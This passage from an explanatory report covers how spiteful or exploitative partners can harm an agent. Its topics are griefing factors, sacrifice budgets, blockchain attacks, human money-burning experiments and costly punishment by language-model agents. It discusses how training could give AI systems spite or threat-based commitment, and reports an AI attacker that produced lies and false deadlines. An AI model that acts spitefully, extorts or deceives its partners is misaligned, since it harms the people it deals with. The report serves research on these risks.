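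Guo and colleagues also retrained the victims to resist each attacker. In StarCraft II, a victim retrained against the attacker that maximised its own reward won or drew 87% of matches against that attacker, but only 4% against the attacker that maximised the difference between its reward and the victim's. A victim retrained against the difference attacker won or drew 89% of matches against it and 99% against the attacker that maximised only its own reward. Learning to resist a purely self-interested attacker therefore gave almost no protection against one that was also trained to lower the victim's reward. As with the hardened language models, a newly trained attacker might still do better against the retrained victims.

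### A limit on the total sacrifice

An evaluator may find it easier to specify how much payoff a partner can give up than how much it values harm. The sacrifice budget, δ, limits how far the partner's payoff may fall below the best it could attain. Among the responses that fall short of that best payoff by less than δ, the partner picks the one that is worst for the agent. The partner becomes an exploiter that breaks ties against the agent as δ shrinks to zero, and it becomes the spiteful adversary once δ is large enough to allow every response.

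Against policy 1, the supplier gets its highest payoff, 8, by overcharging. Cheap sabotage lowers that payoff by 3, and sabotage at any cost lowers it by 8. The buyer therefore gets 4 if δ is at most 3, 0 if δ is above 3 but at most 8, and −2 if δ is above 8.

The supplier passes through the same three choices whether w or δ rises, but this isn't true in general. Against policy 3, cheap sabotage lowers the supplier's payoff by 2.5 and the buyer's by only 1. A weighted partner never chooses it, because any w high enough to make cheap sabotage better than overcharging makes sabotage at any cost better still. A partner with a budget of 3 does choose it, because no other option within that budget does more harm.

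The rankings also differ. Under policy 2, cheap sabotage makes the supplier lose 4 and the buyer lose 8. A partner willing to give up half a unit for each unit of harm will do it, but a partner with a budget δ of 4 or less can't. Policy 2 therefore stays in first place until δ exceeds 4, whereas it loses first place as soon as w exceeds 0.5. Policy 3, which was best at w = 1, does not rank first alone under any budget.

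A budget also turns some of the sudden jumps into gradual declines. Against tit-for-tat, a partner can earn at most 302 points over 100 rounds. Each extra round of defection before the last lowers both players' scores by 2 points. Because the partner can't lead by more than 5, an agent whose partner gives up c points loses at most 3 + c. A budget of 20 points therefore limits the agent's loss to less than 23, however much harm the partner wants to do.

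In cooperative tasks, testing with a partner on a limited budget can distinguish policies that testing with a spiteful adversary can't. In a small game from Lauffer and colleagues, both players get 1 for matching A with C or B with D, 0 for a mismatch and −1 if the partner plays E. With a budget δ of 1.2, the partner can give up 1 to mismatch an agent that always plays A, leaving that agent with 0. Against an agent that tosses a coin between A and B, C and D both average 0.5, and the partner would lose 1.5 by playing E, which is over budget. The coin-tosser therefore keeps its 0.5 and is rated more robust. But with a budget of 1.6, the partner could play E against the coin-tosser, which would then score −1. The agent that always plays A would still score 0, because the partner would lose 2 by playing E against it.

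These calculations assume that the partner commits to one response. If it can randomise and only its average sacrifice counts against its budget, even a small budget lets it do some harm. Against policy 1, a supplier with a budget slightly above 1.5 could sabotage cheaply half the time and overcharge the rest of the time, which would cut the buyer's payoff from 4 to 2.

### Choosing a policy for a partner with a budget

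So far, the agent's policy has been fixed. Gan and colleagues study the designer's problem of choosing a policy when the partner has a sacrifice budget. The agent is again the leader and the partner the follower. If the leader's policy is x, the follower's possible responses are all the actions j whose payoff to the follower, p(x, j), satisfies

p(x, j) > max p(x, j′) − δ,

where the maximum is over all of the follower's actions j′. The leader chooses the policy with the highest guaranteed payoff, assuming that the follower picks whichever of these responses is worst for the leader. The result is a δ-robust Stackelberg equilibrium.

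Gan and colleagues don't assume that a follower that seems to give up some of its payoff is malicious. The leader may have misjudged the follower's payoffs, or the follower may have misread the leader's policy or failed to find its best response. For example, if the leader's estimate of each of the follower's payoffs may be wrong by up to ε, a perfectly selfish follower can appear to give up as much as 2ε. A policy that is safe against every response within the budget is safe whatever the reason for the response.

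In the earlier example, the buyer inspects a fraction q of deliveries. The supplier earns 2 by being honest and an average of 4(1 − q) by faking. Faking is outside the supplier's budget if it earns at least δ less than honesty, so the buyer needs 4(1 − q) ≤ 2 − δ, which means q ≥ 0.5 + δ/4. At the smallest such q, the buyer averages 6 − 2q = 5 − δ/2 after paying for inspections.

| Sacrifice budget | Best inspection rate | Buyer's guaranteed average |
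|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | just over 50% | just under 5 |
| 1 | 75% | 4.5 |
| 2 | 100% | 4 |
| Above 2 | 0% | 0 |

Up to δ = 2, the buyer gives up little to be robust. Beyond that, it can't deter faking even by inspecting everything, so it does best not to inspect and to accept its maximin payoff of 0.

Gan and colleagues prove that in every game, the leader's guaranteed payoff never rises as δ grows. They also prove that this payoff is at least the maximin value and at most the strong Stackelberg value, which assumes a selfish follower who breaks ties in the leader's favour.

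How quickly the leader's guaranteed payoff falls as δ grows depends on the inducibility gap, Δ. For each of the follower's responses, there is a largest margin by which the leader can make the follower prefer it to every other response, and Δ is the smallest of these margins. In the inspection game Δ is 2, because inspecting everything makes honesty better for the supplier by 2 and inspecting nothing makes faking better by 2. If Δ is positive, the guaranteed payoff approaches the strong Stackelberg value as δ approaches zero. For any δ below Δ, the guaranteed payoff changes continuously with δ, and the leader loses at most a fraction δ/Δ of the range of its payoffs.

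The proof constructs a suitable policy by mixing two others. The leader uses its ordinary optimal policy with probability 1 − δ/Δ, and the policy that most strongly encourages the response it wants with probability δ/Δ. In the inspection game, these policies are inspection rates of 50% and 100%, and mixing them gives the rates in the table.

When δ is at least Δ, the guaranteed payoff can jump, as it does in the inspection game when δ is just above 2. Continuity is also not guaranteed when Δ is negative. Δ is negative for the buyer with three policies because overcharging is the supplier's favourite response to each of them, and no mixture of them can make sabotage its favourite.

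Using one of the extreme policies doesn't solve the problem. Against a supplier with a budget of 1, inspecting 75% of deliveries guarantees 4.5, while inspecting half guarantees −1 and inspecting none guarantees 0. Gan and colleagues construct a game where both extreme policies fall short of the robust one by at least a quarter of the payoff range.

The definition uses a strict inequality so that a best policy always exists. If the follower could also choose responses that give up exactly δ of its payoff, the buyer would have to inspect more than 0.5 + δ/4 of deliveries. Any such rate could be lowered slightly and still work, so there would be no best one.

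Efficient methods exist for computing the strong Stackelberg and maximin policies, but Gan and colleagues prove that even getting close to the robust policy is NP-hard. Their exact method may have to consider every set of responses that could fall within the budget, and the number of sets doubles with each action the follower has. Their approximate method is faster, but still slower than methods usually considered efficient. Evaluation is easier when the policy is fixed and the partner's responses fit in a list, because evaluators only need to remove the responses that are over budget and find the worst of the rest.

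### Griefing factors

Designers of blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain together, often compare acts of sabotage by their griefing factor. This is the harm to the victim divided by the attacker's own loss. The term comes from video games, where "griefing" means spoiling other people's play without benefiting from it.

George gives a two-player example in *An analysis of griefs and griefing factors*. Alice and Bob each choose A or B, and neither can do better than A. If Alice expects Bob to play A, she can switch to B, which costs her $1 and him $2, so the griefing factor is 2. Alice switches if her harm weight w is above 0.5.

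A designer can calculate griefing factors from the game's payoffs without knowing what an attacker might gain outside it. If every factor is small, an attacker needs a large outside reward to make sabotage worthwhile.

The factor is infinite when the attacker loses nothing by doing harm. *Discouragement Attacks* (Buterin, 2018) also treats it as infinite when the attacker profits, while George excludes that case. If the formula were applied to attackers who gain, a move that benefits both players could get the same score as one that hurts both.

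Buterin's examples come from proof-of-stake systems, where computers called validators put down deposits and earn rewards for signing messages that keep the ledger consistent. Suppose that N validators share a fixed reward R equally, and that an attacker who controls just over half of them ignores everyone else's messages. The victims lose their entire reward and the attacker loses nothing, so the factor is infinite.

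The designer can make this attack costly by reducing everyone's reward in proportion to the number of missing signatures. An attacker who controls half of the validators and blocks k others then loses Rk/2N, while the blocked validators together lose Rk/N. If k is small, the remaining validators lose almost as much as the attacker, so the total harm is about three times the attacker's loss. If the attacker blocks the whole other half, no others remain to be harmed, and the factor is 2. A minority can also do harm by going offline, but its factor is only about 1 for a small group and falls towards 1/2 as the group approaches half.

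These factors assume that the victims stay. Buterin is mainly concerned with attacks that drive them away, because the validators who remain may then earn more. In one version of his model, the total reward is fixed and everyone who stays eventually recovers half of what each victim first lost. If the attacker has half of the validators and a griefing factor of 3, it first loses a third as much as the victims do. It later recovers half of the victims' initial loss, for a net gain of a sixth of that loss. An evaluator who kept the set of validators fixed would see a partner accept a loss to do harm. Over a longer period in which victims can leave, the same behaviour is profitable, so an exploiter would choose it too.

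### When the rules can't tell who is at fault

George calculates griefing factors for Ethereum, a large proof-of-stake blockchain, using its rules and typical participation in June 2023. Validators take turns producing blocks of transactions and regularly vote on which recent blocks are correct. A vote earns a reward for the voter and for the producer who includes it in a block. Each voter's reward also depends on how many others vote correctly and on time.

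A voter can do harm by sending its vote too late for the next block. A block producer can do harm by leaving out a vote that arrived on time. The figures below follow from George's formulas, on a scale where a validator's normal reward for one round of voting and block production is 100:

| Who does the harm | Cost to itself | Harm to the other party | Factor against the other party | Factor against everyone |
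|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter, by voting late | 21.7 | 12.5 | 0.577 | 1.150 |
| Producer, by leaving out the vote | 12.5 | 21.7 | 1.732 | 2.724 |

The last column is higher because one missing vote also reduces the other voters' rewards by about 21.7 in total. A later producer recovers 9.3 by including the parts of the vote that still count.

The factors of 0.577 and 1.732 are reciprocals. In both cases, Ethereum's software can establish only that the vote is missing from the block, so the voter loses 21.7 and the producer loses 12.5 whoever was responsible. The factor is 12.5/21.7 if the voter did it and 21.7/12.5 if the producer did. The same argument applies whenever the rules can't distinguish between two culprits. If one loses x and the other y, the factors are y/x and x/y. Their product is 1, so at least one is 1 or more.

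Buterin calls this situation speaker–listener equivalence, since an observer can't tell whether someone failed to speak or someone else refused to listen. A designer can't remove the problem by adjusting the penalties. A larger penalty for producers would discourage them from leaving out votes, but it would also let voters hurt them more effectively by voting late. Equal penalties make both factors 1, and unequal penalties raise one of them above 1.

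### Which baseline the harm counts from

A griefing factor compares an act with something else that the partner could have done, and the choice of comparison can change it greatly. These are the factors for the supplier's two kinds of sabotage against policy 1:

| | Compared with dealing fairly | Compared with overcharging |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage cheaply | 6/1 = 6 | 4/3 ≈ 1.33 |
| Sabotage at any cost | 8/6 ≈ 1.33 | 6/8 = 0.75 |

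Cheap sabotage is less of a threat than its factor of 6 suggests. A supplier that would otherwise have dealt fairly gives up 1 unit of its own payoff to destroy 6 of the buyer's, but one that would otherwise have overcharged gives up 3 to do only 4 units of additional harm. With w at 0.2, for example, the supplier prefers cheap sabotage, which is worth 5 to it, to dealing fairly, which is worth 6 − 1.2, or 4.8. But it overcharges, because that is worth 8 − 0.8, or 7.2.

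George proves that the choice of baseline has no effect on the equilibria. He describes each player's willingness to do harm by a number λ, the lowest griefing factor at which the player will act. With two players, the partner then maximises

p + (a_b − a)/λ,

where a_b is what the agent would have got if the partner had taken the baseline action. The agent's policy and the baseline action determine a_b, and nothing else the partner does can alter it. Changing the baseline therefore adds the same amount to the value of every option and leaves the partner's ranking unchanged. Without that constant, the objective is p − a/λ, which is the weighted objective with w = 1/λ. A partner that insists on a factor of at least 4 is one that will pay at most a quarter of a unit for each unit of harm.

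An evaluator who wants to predict a partner's behaviour should therefore measure griefing factors from the partner's most profitable response. The reciprocal of the largest factor is the value of w at which the partner stops acting as an exploiter. For policy 1 the largest factor is 4/3, so the supplier turns to sabotage at w = 3/4. For policy 2 it is 2, from cheap sabotage, and for policy 3 it is 5/6.5, from sabotage at any cost, which gives the thresholds of 0.5 and 1.3 found above.

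When all the players can adjust their policies, a willingness to do harm can also remove an equilibrium. George analyses a three-player coordination game in which one equilibrium exists however spiteful the players are. Another exists only if every player's λ is at least 4, so it disappears if even one player would give up more than a quarter of a unit of its own payoff to cut the others' combined payoff by one. George also models cryptocurrency miners, who compete for rewards by using energy and can hurt their rivals by using more than is profitable. That game has a single equilibrium, which shifts smoothly instead of disappearing as the miners become more willing to do harm.

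## Why a partner may pay to do harm

The harm weight and the sacrifice budget describe how much a partner will give up to do harm, but they don't explain why many people are willing to do so. Jeon and Mago (2026), in *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, review experiments in which people can destroy someone else's money without gaining from it. In a meta-analysis they cite, which pools the results of many studies, participants used this option about 30% of the time and destroyed about 20% of the amount allowed.

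Some partners do harm to get ahead of a rival, some to win a bet outside the game, and some to back up a threat. Others seem to enjoy it, or think the victim deserves it. Knowing the reason helps predict when the harm will stop. A partner that uses harm as a threat has no reason to continue once threats no longer work, while a partner that enjoys harm will carry on.

### Getting ahead of rivals

In biology, a strategy is evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative can spread once everyone uses it. John Maynard Smith's concept assumed an infinite population, and Schaffer (1988) extended it to finite ones in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*. Population size matters because an individual's success under selection depends on how well it does relative to the others. Harming one of three rivals noticeably lowers their average, but when there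 are millions of rivals, harming one barely changes the average and leaves the spiteful individual worse off with no benefit in return.

Suppose n players compete, and each player's success depends on its payoff minus the average payoff of the other n − 1. An act that lowers the player's own payoff by c and the others' payoffs by a total of H improves the player's standing if H/(n − 1) is greater than c. The player therefore behaves as if it had a harm weight w of 1/(n − 1), which is 1 with two players and 0.01 with 101.

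Cheung, Leonardos and colleagues (2021), in *From Griefing to Stability in Blockchain Mining Economies*, apply this idea to cryptocurrency miners like those in George's model. Miners pay for computing power and divide a fixed revenue, v, in proportion to how much of it each one runs. If miner i runs xᵢ units at a cost of cᵢ each, and all the miners together run X units, its payoff is:

uᵢ = v·xᵢ/X − cᵢxᵢ

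Two miners split a revenue of 100 in proportion to the units they run, and each unit costs 1. If the agent runs 25 units, the partner's payoff from running x units is 100x/(x + 25) − x, which is highest at x = 25. By symmetry, both miners running 25 units is a Nash equilibrium, and each keeps 25 after costs. The table shows what happens when they run more.

| Agent's units | Partner's units | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff |
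|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 25 | 50 | 8.33 | 16.67 |
| 25 | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 60 | −4.55 | −5.45 |

If a partner doubles its computing power from 25 to 50 units, it loses 8.33 and the agent loses 16.67, a griefing factor of 2. The partner now earns more than the agent instead of the same amount. Cheung and colleagues prove that at every equilibrium of this game, a miner can make the others lose more than it loses itself. If v is 1 and one of n miners adds Δ units to its equilibrium amount, its griefing factor against all the others is (n − 1)/(Δ·Σcⱼ), where Σcⱼ is the sum of all the miners' unit costs.

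This ratio grows without limit as Δ shrinks, even though the harm becomes negligible. Going from 25 units to 26 has a griefing factor of 50, but the agent loses less than 1. Cheung and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest looking at the absolute loss alongside the factor.

The incentive to overspend disappears when every miner runs n/(n − 1) times its equilibrium amount. For two miners that is 50 units each, and a partner that goes up to 60 loses more than the agent does. But at 50 units each, the miners spend all their revenue on computing, so each has given up a profit of 25 without getting ahead of the other.

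Mining is an example of a Tullock contest, in which rivals spend money to win a prize, and spending more brings a larger share or a better chance of winning. *Altruism and Spite in Tullock Contest* (Milchtaich and Zahojay, 2023) shows that mutual spite can only reduce the material payoffs of two contestants. Selection can still favour spite, because selection rewards doing better than the rival, even if both do badly. *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests* (Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov, 2003) finds that evolutionarily stable contestants may together spend more than the prize is worth. *Evolutionary determinants of war* (Konrad and Morath, 2013) applies Schaffer's concept to small groups of players, such as neighbouring countries. Players with evolutionarily stable preferences fight rather than accept some peaceful divisions of resources that players at a Nash equilibrium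 would accept.

Gaining relative standing can also lead to ordinary profit. If the partner runs 75 units, an agent with slightly higher costs than in the example makes a loss and may leave, and the partner can then cut its spending and keep all the revenue. Cheung and colleagues think that such overspending helps to explain why mining uses so much energy and why a few large miners dominate it. Their theorem shows that the incentive exists, but not that real miners respond to it, and large miners might also dominate because they buy electricity and equipment more cheaply. When every miner's capacity is tiny compared with the whole network's, no single miner can noticeably reduce the others' shares, so griefing becomes irrelevant.

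### Profits outside the game

A partner that loses money in the game may be making more elsewhere. Ford and Böhme (2019), in *Rationality is Self-Defeating in Permissionless Systems*, argue that this possibility undermines any open system whose security depends on attacks being unprofitable. Their attacker is a short-seller, who borrows an asset, sells it, and profits by buying it back at a lower price before returning it.

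The argument rests on three assumptions:

- **The system is open.** Anyone can join under an anonymous identity, so the police can't be expected to find or punish an attacker. Modest entry fees make no difference.
- **The system is not the largest thing in the economy.** Someone outside it can raise or borrow funds comparable to its total value, at least for a while.
- **The system really does depend on its participants avoiding some unprofitable behaviour.** If enough of them behaved that way, the system would fail or become more likely to fail. A system without such a weakness already withstands Byzantine faults, so its designers didn't need to assume anything about motives.

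The attacker joins the system and behaves well until it can attack. Meanwhile, it gradually builds up a short position on an outside market, trading with people who believe the system is secure. It then attacks, the failure becomes public, the price falls, and the attacker profits from its short position. If the attack costs 10 and the attacker has sold short tokens worth 100, it makes a profit when the price falls by more than 10%, ignoring borrowing costs. If the attack works only half the time and a failed attack leaves the price unchanged, a successful attack must lower the price by more than 20% for the attacker to profit on average.

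Ford and Böhme conclude that designers of open systems should plan for Byzantine behaviour from the start. They compare their attacker to investors who helped cause the financial crisis of 2007–2008 and profited from it by buying credit default swaps, which pay out when a borrower defaults. They also suggest that some real attacks on cryptocurrencies, in which one party gains control of most of the computing power, may be special cases of the attack they describe.

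Ford and Böhme call their argument a rough, informal sketch, and it establishes less than they conclude. An outside market gives someone a motive to attack, but the attack is profitable only if enough people take the other side of the bet and the price falls far enough to cover the costs. Ford and Böhme note that researchers know of many attacks that should be profitable even without a short sale, yet such attacks on large systems are rare, which they attribute to frictions such as risk aversion. The argument also doesn't necessarily apply where participants have verified identities and can be sued or jailed, as in a closed network of companies or a national digital currency.

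*Casper*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, measures the outside motive by the *ulterior factor*, the amount attackers gain outside the system divided by the amount they lose inside it. In the post's example, a rival cryptocurrency attacks an Ethereum worth $30 billion. The resulting failure wipes out 20% of that value, or $6 billion, and the rival expects a fifth of the loss, $1.2 billion, to flow into its own currency. If validators have deposited $360 million in total and the attacker forfeits a third of that, $120 million, the ulterior factor is 10. With total deposits of $3.6 billion, the attacker would forfeit $1.2 billion and break even. The post therefore recommends larger deposits, but notes that nobody can observe the outside gains directly.

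If the outside profit is proportional to the harm, it affects the partner's choices in the same way as spite. A partner that earns b outside the game for every unit the agent loses ranks its options by p − b·a, just as a partner with a harm weight of b does. The ulterior factor is then b times the griefing factor, and the attack is profitable when this product is above 1. An evaluator who can see only the payoffs inside the game can't tell whether such a partner is acting out of spite or for outside profit.

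### Threats and punishment

A partner may also do harm now to get a better deal later. Suppose the buyer and the supplier from the earlier example trade for ten rounds, and this time the buyer can refuse to pay the higher price. If the buyer accepts the price, the payoffs are (4, 8). If it refuses, the supplier can either deal fairly, for payoffs of (6, 6), or sabotage the delivery at little loss to itself, for (0, 5).

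In a single round, sabotage looks like spite, because the supplier loses 1 compared with the fair deal and the buyer loses 6. Over ten rounds, the result depends on how the buyer reacts. The table shows the supplier's most profitable plan against each of three buyer policies, with ten fair deals as the reference outcome.

| Buyer's policy | Supplier's best plan | Own loss (L) | Partner gain (G) | Destroyed value (D) |
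|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in to a threat | Threaten, then charge more in every round | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Gives in after one sabotaged delivery | Sabotage once, then charge more for nine rounds | 24 | 17 | 7 |
| Never gives in | Deal fairly | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Against the buyer that gives in after one bad delivery, the supplier's gain is −1 in the first round and 17 over all ten. The same sabotage therefore counts as spite in a one-round test and as exploitation in a longer one. Even if the supplier had to spoil six deliveries before the buyer gave in, it would earn 62 in total instead of 60.

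When the buyer gives in at once, the supplier never sabotages a delivery. The buyer still loses 20, all of it through higher prices, so a record of the trades would show no damage. When the buyer never gives in, a greedy supplier has no reason to carry out its threat. But the buyer would lose 60 if the supplier sabotaged every delivery anyway, so a policy that is safe against extortion can still lose a lot to a spiteful partner.

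A threat works only if the other side believes it. In the last round, a greedy supplier would rather deal fairly than carry out its threat, because sabotage would cost it 1 and no later round could make up the loss. A supplier with a harm weight above 1/6 would carry it out, because it would value 6 units of harm more than the 1 it lost. A buyer that knows this may pay up, and the supplier then profits from its spite without harming anyone. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies conflict involving advanced AI, describes spite used this way as a commitment device. It suggests that human vengefulness may have evolved as a deterrent, even though people often take revenge in ways that deter nobody.

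Punishment can benefit the punisher in the same way. In a common experiment, four people receive 20 tokens in each of ten rounds and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 to each of the four, so contributing one costs the contributor 0.6 but leaves the group 0.6 better off. In some versions, the players can then pay 1 token to remove 3 from someone else. The punisher loses that token in the current round but recovers it if the punished player responds by contributing 2.5 more tokens over the remaining rounds.

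In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) cites human results in which final-round contributions averaged 3.0 tokens without punishment and 15.2 with it. Punishment therefore got people to contribute more, and their contributions made the group richer, whereas the supplier's extortion did not. Hope of a later benefit can't fully explain why people punish, though. Nobody can profit from punishing in the last round, so people who contribute then to avoid punishment must expect others to punish at a loss.

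### A taste for harm

To find out whether people will pay to do harm for its own sake, experimenters try to remove every other reason. *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (Zizzo and Oswald, 2001) reports an early test on anonymous groups of four people, mostly students. Everyone first won or lost money by betting. Everyone also knew that two people in each group received extra money based only on the alphabetical order of their surnames. All four could then pay to "burn" the others' money, in a single round. Burning one unit cost 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 or 0.25 units, depending on the session.

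Zizzo and Oswald found that 62.5% of participants burned someone's money, and the average participant lost 48.7% of their earnings this way. The amount burned hardly changed between prices of 0.02 and 0.1, and it fell noticeably only at 0.25, the highest price, where they had expected burning to stop. Anyone who burned at that price was acting on a harm weight of at least 0.25.

Pure malice explains only part of this. Most people burned the richest players' money at least as heavily as anyone else's, and people who hadn't received the gifts cared whether others had won their money or been given it. The favoured players seem to have expected attacks and burned others' money in return. The 48.7% figure also combines the damage from up to three attackers. In a later experiment that Zizzo reports in *Fear the Evil Eye*, only one randomly chosen person's decision took effect. Almost half the participants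 still burned money, but they eliminated only about 23% of the others' earnings.

Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, removed the inequality by giving all 40 students the same expected earnings for evaluating magazine advertisements. After each round, each member of a pair could destroy up to 80 cents of the other's income. In the open version, each could see what the other had done. In the hidden version, a random draw also destroyed some money, so victims usually couldn't tell how much of their loss was deliberate.

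Participants destroyed money in 8.5% of decisions in the open version and 39.4% in the hidden one, where nobody could identify them. Destruction in the open version soon faded, apparently because victims retaliated, but it jumped in the final round, when they no longer could. Destroying money was free, so the experiment doesn't measure how much people will pay to do harm. It is relevant to exploiters with several equally profitable replies, because participants in the hidden version often chose the option that hurt their partner.

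Abbink and Herrmann (2009), in *The Moral Costs of Nastiness*, charged people for destroying another player's money and let them play only once. According to Jeon and Mago, destroying money cost a fifth of the amount destroyed, and 25.8% of participants did it when the loss could be mistaken for chance, compared with 10% when it couldn't. Those who did it had a harm weight of at least 0.2 in that situation. But many of them were also afraid, not just nasty. Of those who destroyed money, 56.3% in the hidden version and 85.7% in the open version expected the other player to do the same to them.

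Fear has a much larger effect when striking first offers protection. Jeon and Mago describe a game by Abbink and de Haan in which a player can pay to wipe out a partner's earnings and leave the partner unable to strike back. The destruction rate was 77.8% when both players had this power and zero when only one did. In a similar game by Simunovic and colleagues, about half of the participants struck when both could, compared with 4% when only one could. When the researchers added a defence option, most of the would-be attackers chose it instead.

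Other one-sided experiments do find that some people do harm when fear is not a motive. Jeon and Mago report rates of 15.5% in one and about 11% in another, where destruction was free. They also describe experiments by Bauer and colleagues, with more than 10,000 participants, in which the rate rose from roughly 4% to 13% when people decided in groups and nobody could trace the choice to an individual. In almost all the experiments they review where destruction has a cost, the destroyer pays less than the victim loses. There is therefore little evidence about how many people have a harm weight of 1 or more, the level at which a partner wrecks a task whose payoffs it shares equally with the agent.

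People's willingness to do harm also depends on what they think of the victim. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) asked 491 people in Britain to judge workers who had earned a bonus by counting emojis in pictures. Some of these workers could look up a language model's answer on each of five tasks. Each judge had 40 tokens, worth a penny each, and every token spent destroyed five tokens of a worker's 100-token bonus. Every worker had a perfect score, and none could retaliate. The table shows the average share of the bonus the judges destroyed.

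| Tasks done with the model's help | Judges saw the actual number | Judges saw the worker's own report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

Workers who had no access to the model lost 9.8% on average, although the typical judge took nothing from them. Full reliance on the model raised the loss to 35.8%. The judges rated heavy users as lazier and less competent, and seem to have been punishing earnings they saw as undeserved. They also took slightly more from workers who said they had not used the model than from workers who demonstrably hadn't, presumably because they suspected some of lying. The stakes were small, since destroying 36% of a bonus costs only about 7 pence. Still, a single harm weight can't describe these judges, because their willingness to pay for harm more than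 tripled even though its price was the same in every row of the table.

### Costly punishment by language models

Teo ran the shared-pot game, with the same option to punish, using language-model agents instead of people. The models were from Qwen 2.5, an older open family, and had between 0.5 billion and 32 billion parameters.

Agents that contributed more also received more punishment in the models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. In the 1.5-billion model, each extra token contributed was associated with 0.62 more punishment. The pattern was nearly absent in the 0.5- and 3-billion models, and it reversed in the largest model, which mostly punished low contributors. People who punish generous players are often taking revenge for earlier punishment, but Teo found almost no correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and what it gave out in the next. The threat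 of punishment didn't raise contributions either, and final-round contributions were between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens lower when punishment was available.

This is weak evidence of spite. The targeting pattern changed with the wording of the instructions, and at 7 billion parameters it was reversed in the first round. A small model that removes tokens from a generous player may have misunderstood the rules. Teo's software also recorded any answer it couldn't parse as a decision not to punish, so the true amount of punishment may have been higher.

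In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) tried to infer how much weight agents running on Google's Gemini Pro give to each other's payoffs. In one of their games, two firms choose how much to produce, and each firm's output reduces what the other earns per unit. If the firms produce x₁ and x₂, firm 1 earns x₁(15 − x₁ − x₂). At the Nash equilibrium, each firm produces 5 and earns 25. If both cut back to 3.75, each earns about 28.

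Yao and colleagues assume that each agent maximises its own payoff, plus θ times the other's payoff, minus a penalty for producing a different amount from the other. The size of the penalty depends on a second number, γ. The harm weight w is −θ. Both agents started by producing 5, where θ is 0. One cut its output, the other followed, and by the fifth round both were producing 3.75. At that point θ was 1, so each agent acted as if the other's payoff mattered as much as its own.

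The researchers then made one firm raise its output to 5.625, the most profitable reply to 3.75. The other agent responded by producing 5. If it expected its rival to stay at 5.625, its most profitable output was about 4.7, so it gave up roughly 0.1 in profit to reduce its rival's by about 1.8. Yao and colleagues interpret this as θ falling to 0 and γ rising to 1, meaning that the agent stopped caring about its rival's payoff and tried to match its rival's output. But a single move can't determine two unknowns. If γ is 0 instead, the same move implies a θ of −0.11, a small but positive harm weight. Their formula for how θ changes over time can never produce a negative number, so it can't detect spite.

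Other observations suggest that the agent punished to change its rival's behaviour. When the rival cut its output sharply, the agent returned to 3.75 at once. In the fitted model, agents also stop punishing in the last round, when punishment can no longer influence anyone. However, one of the prompts told agents to punish exploitation, so some of this behaviour may be obedience to that instruction.

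Neither study measures how much a language model will pay to do harm. Teo fixed the price at one token to destroy three, and Yao and colleagues fitted their weights to a handful of moves. A direct test would offer a model several prices, as Zizzo and Oswald did with people, in a single round where nobody has misbehaved and nobody can retaliate. Some prices should be above one token per token destroyed, to find partners willing to lose more than they destroy.

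### How training could produce spite

The Center on Long-Term Risk defines spite as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate other agents' preferences, at least under some conditions. It describes four ways in which training could favour this motivation in an AI system:

- **As a commitment device.** Other agents give in more readily to a system that they believe will accept heavy losses in a conflict.
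- **As a direct route to reward.** If developers keep whichever agent scores highest in a group, an agent can succeed by lowering the others' scores. Guo and colleagues' attackers, which trained on the difference between their own reward and the victim's, had this incentive.
- **By learning from people.** A system that imitates people who retaliate at their own expense may acquire their spite along with their other habits.
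- **By faulty generalisation.** Suppose that agents learn to cooperate because any defection would bring endless punishment. If nobody defects during training, the punishment never happens, and nothing in training discourages it from being far too harsh.

These are hypotheses about training, and the Center on Long-Term Risk presents no experiments that test them. Guo and colleagues found that rewarding relative success produces more harmful behaviour in the training game. Their results don't show whether an agent trained that way would accept a loss to harm others in a different game, where harming them brought no reward.

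Proposed remedies for these causes include selecting agents by their absolute scores, rewarding them for benefiting others, replacing some zero-sum games in training with other tasks that teach the same skills, and filtering spiteful examples out of human data. Developers would also need a way to tell spite from useful punishment, since an agent that never punishes can't deter mistreatment.

An AI known to be less spiteful might get worse deals, which is one objection to reducing spite. In the trading example, a supplier whose harm weight fell below 1/6 could no longer make a believable threat in the last round. The same would be true of an AI that used threats only to defend the people it worked for. The Center on Long-Term Risk replies that rivals will exploit the change only if they notice it, and that they may know little about how developers shaped the AI's preferences or may have already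 committed to a course of action that doesn't depend on them. The Center also expects efforts to reduce spite to matter most when developers have otherwise failed to align the AI with human values, in which case people have less reason to mind if it bargains badly.

The first reply seems to conflict with the idea of spite as a commitment device, which works only if other agents notice the spite. But both could be true at different times. Agents that train together for millions of rounds can learn which of them carry out their threats, while strangers who meet after training may have no way to tell. Training could then favour spite for its value as a threat, and the AI would keep the preference after the threat stopped working. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers reducing spite moderately more likely to do good than harm.

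## Which partner a robustness measure should assume

An evaluator rarely knows what an agent's future partners will want. Most will want money, a few may have a grudge or a bet outside the game, and some will malfunction. A robustness test must still assume a particular partner, and that choice can determine which agent looks best.

### The case for an exploiter

Most of the partners an agent meets in business want to make money. A supplier, a rival bidder or a copper thief does harm only when it is profitable, so an exploiter is a reasonable model of all three. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* makes the same assumption when it tests strategies against a "perfectly rational selfish opponent". An exploiter also provides a demanding test. When Wang and colleagues selected prompts only by profit, their attacker produced lies and false deadlines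 that nobody had suggested to it.

Testing an agent against an exploiter can also show whether the agent gives its partner a reason to behave well. Inspecting just over half of deliveries keeps a greedy supplier honest, but testing only against a spiteful adversary would make the inspections look like wasted money.

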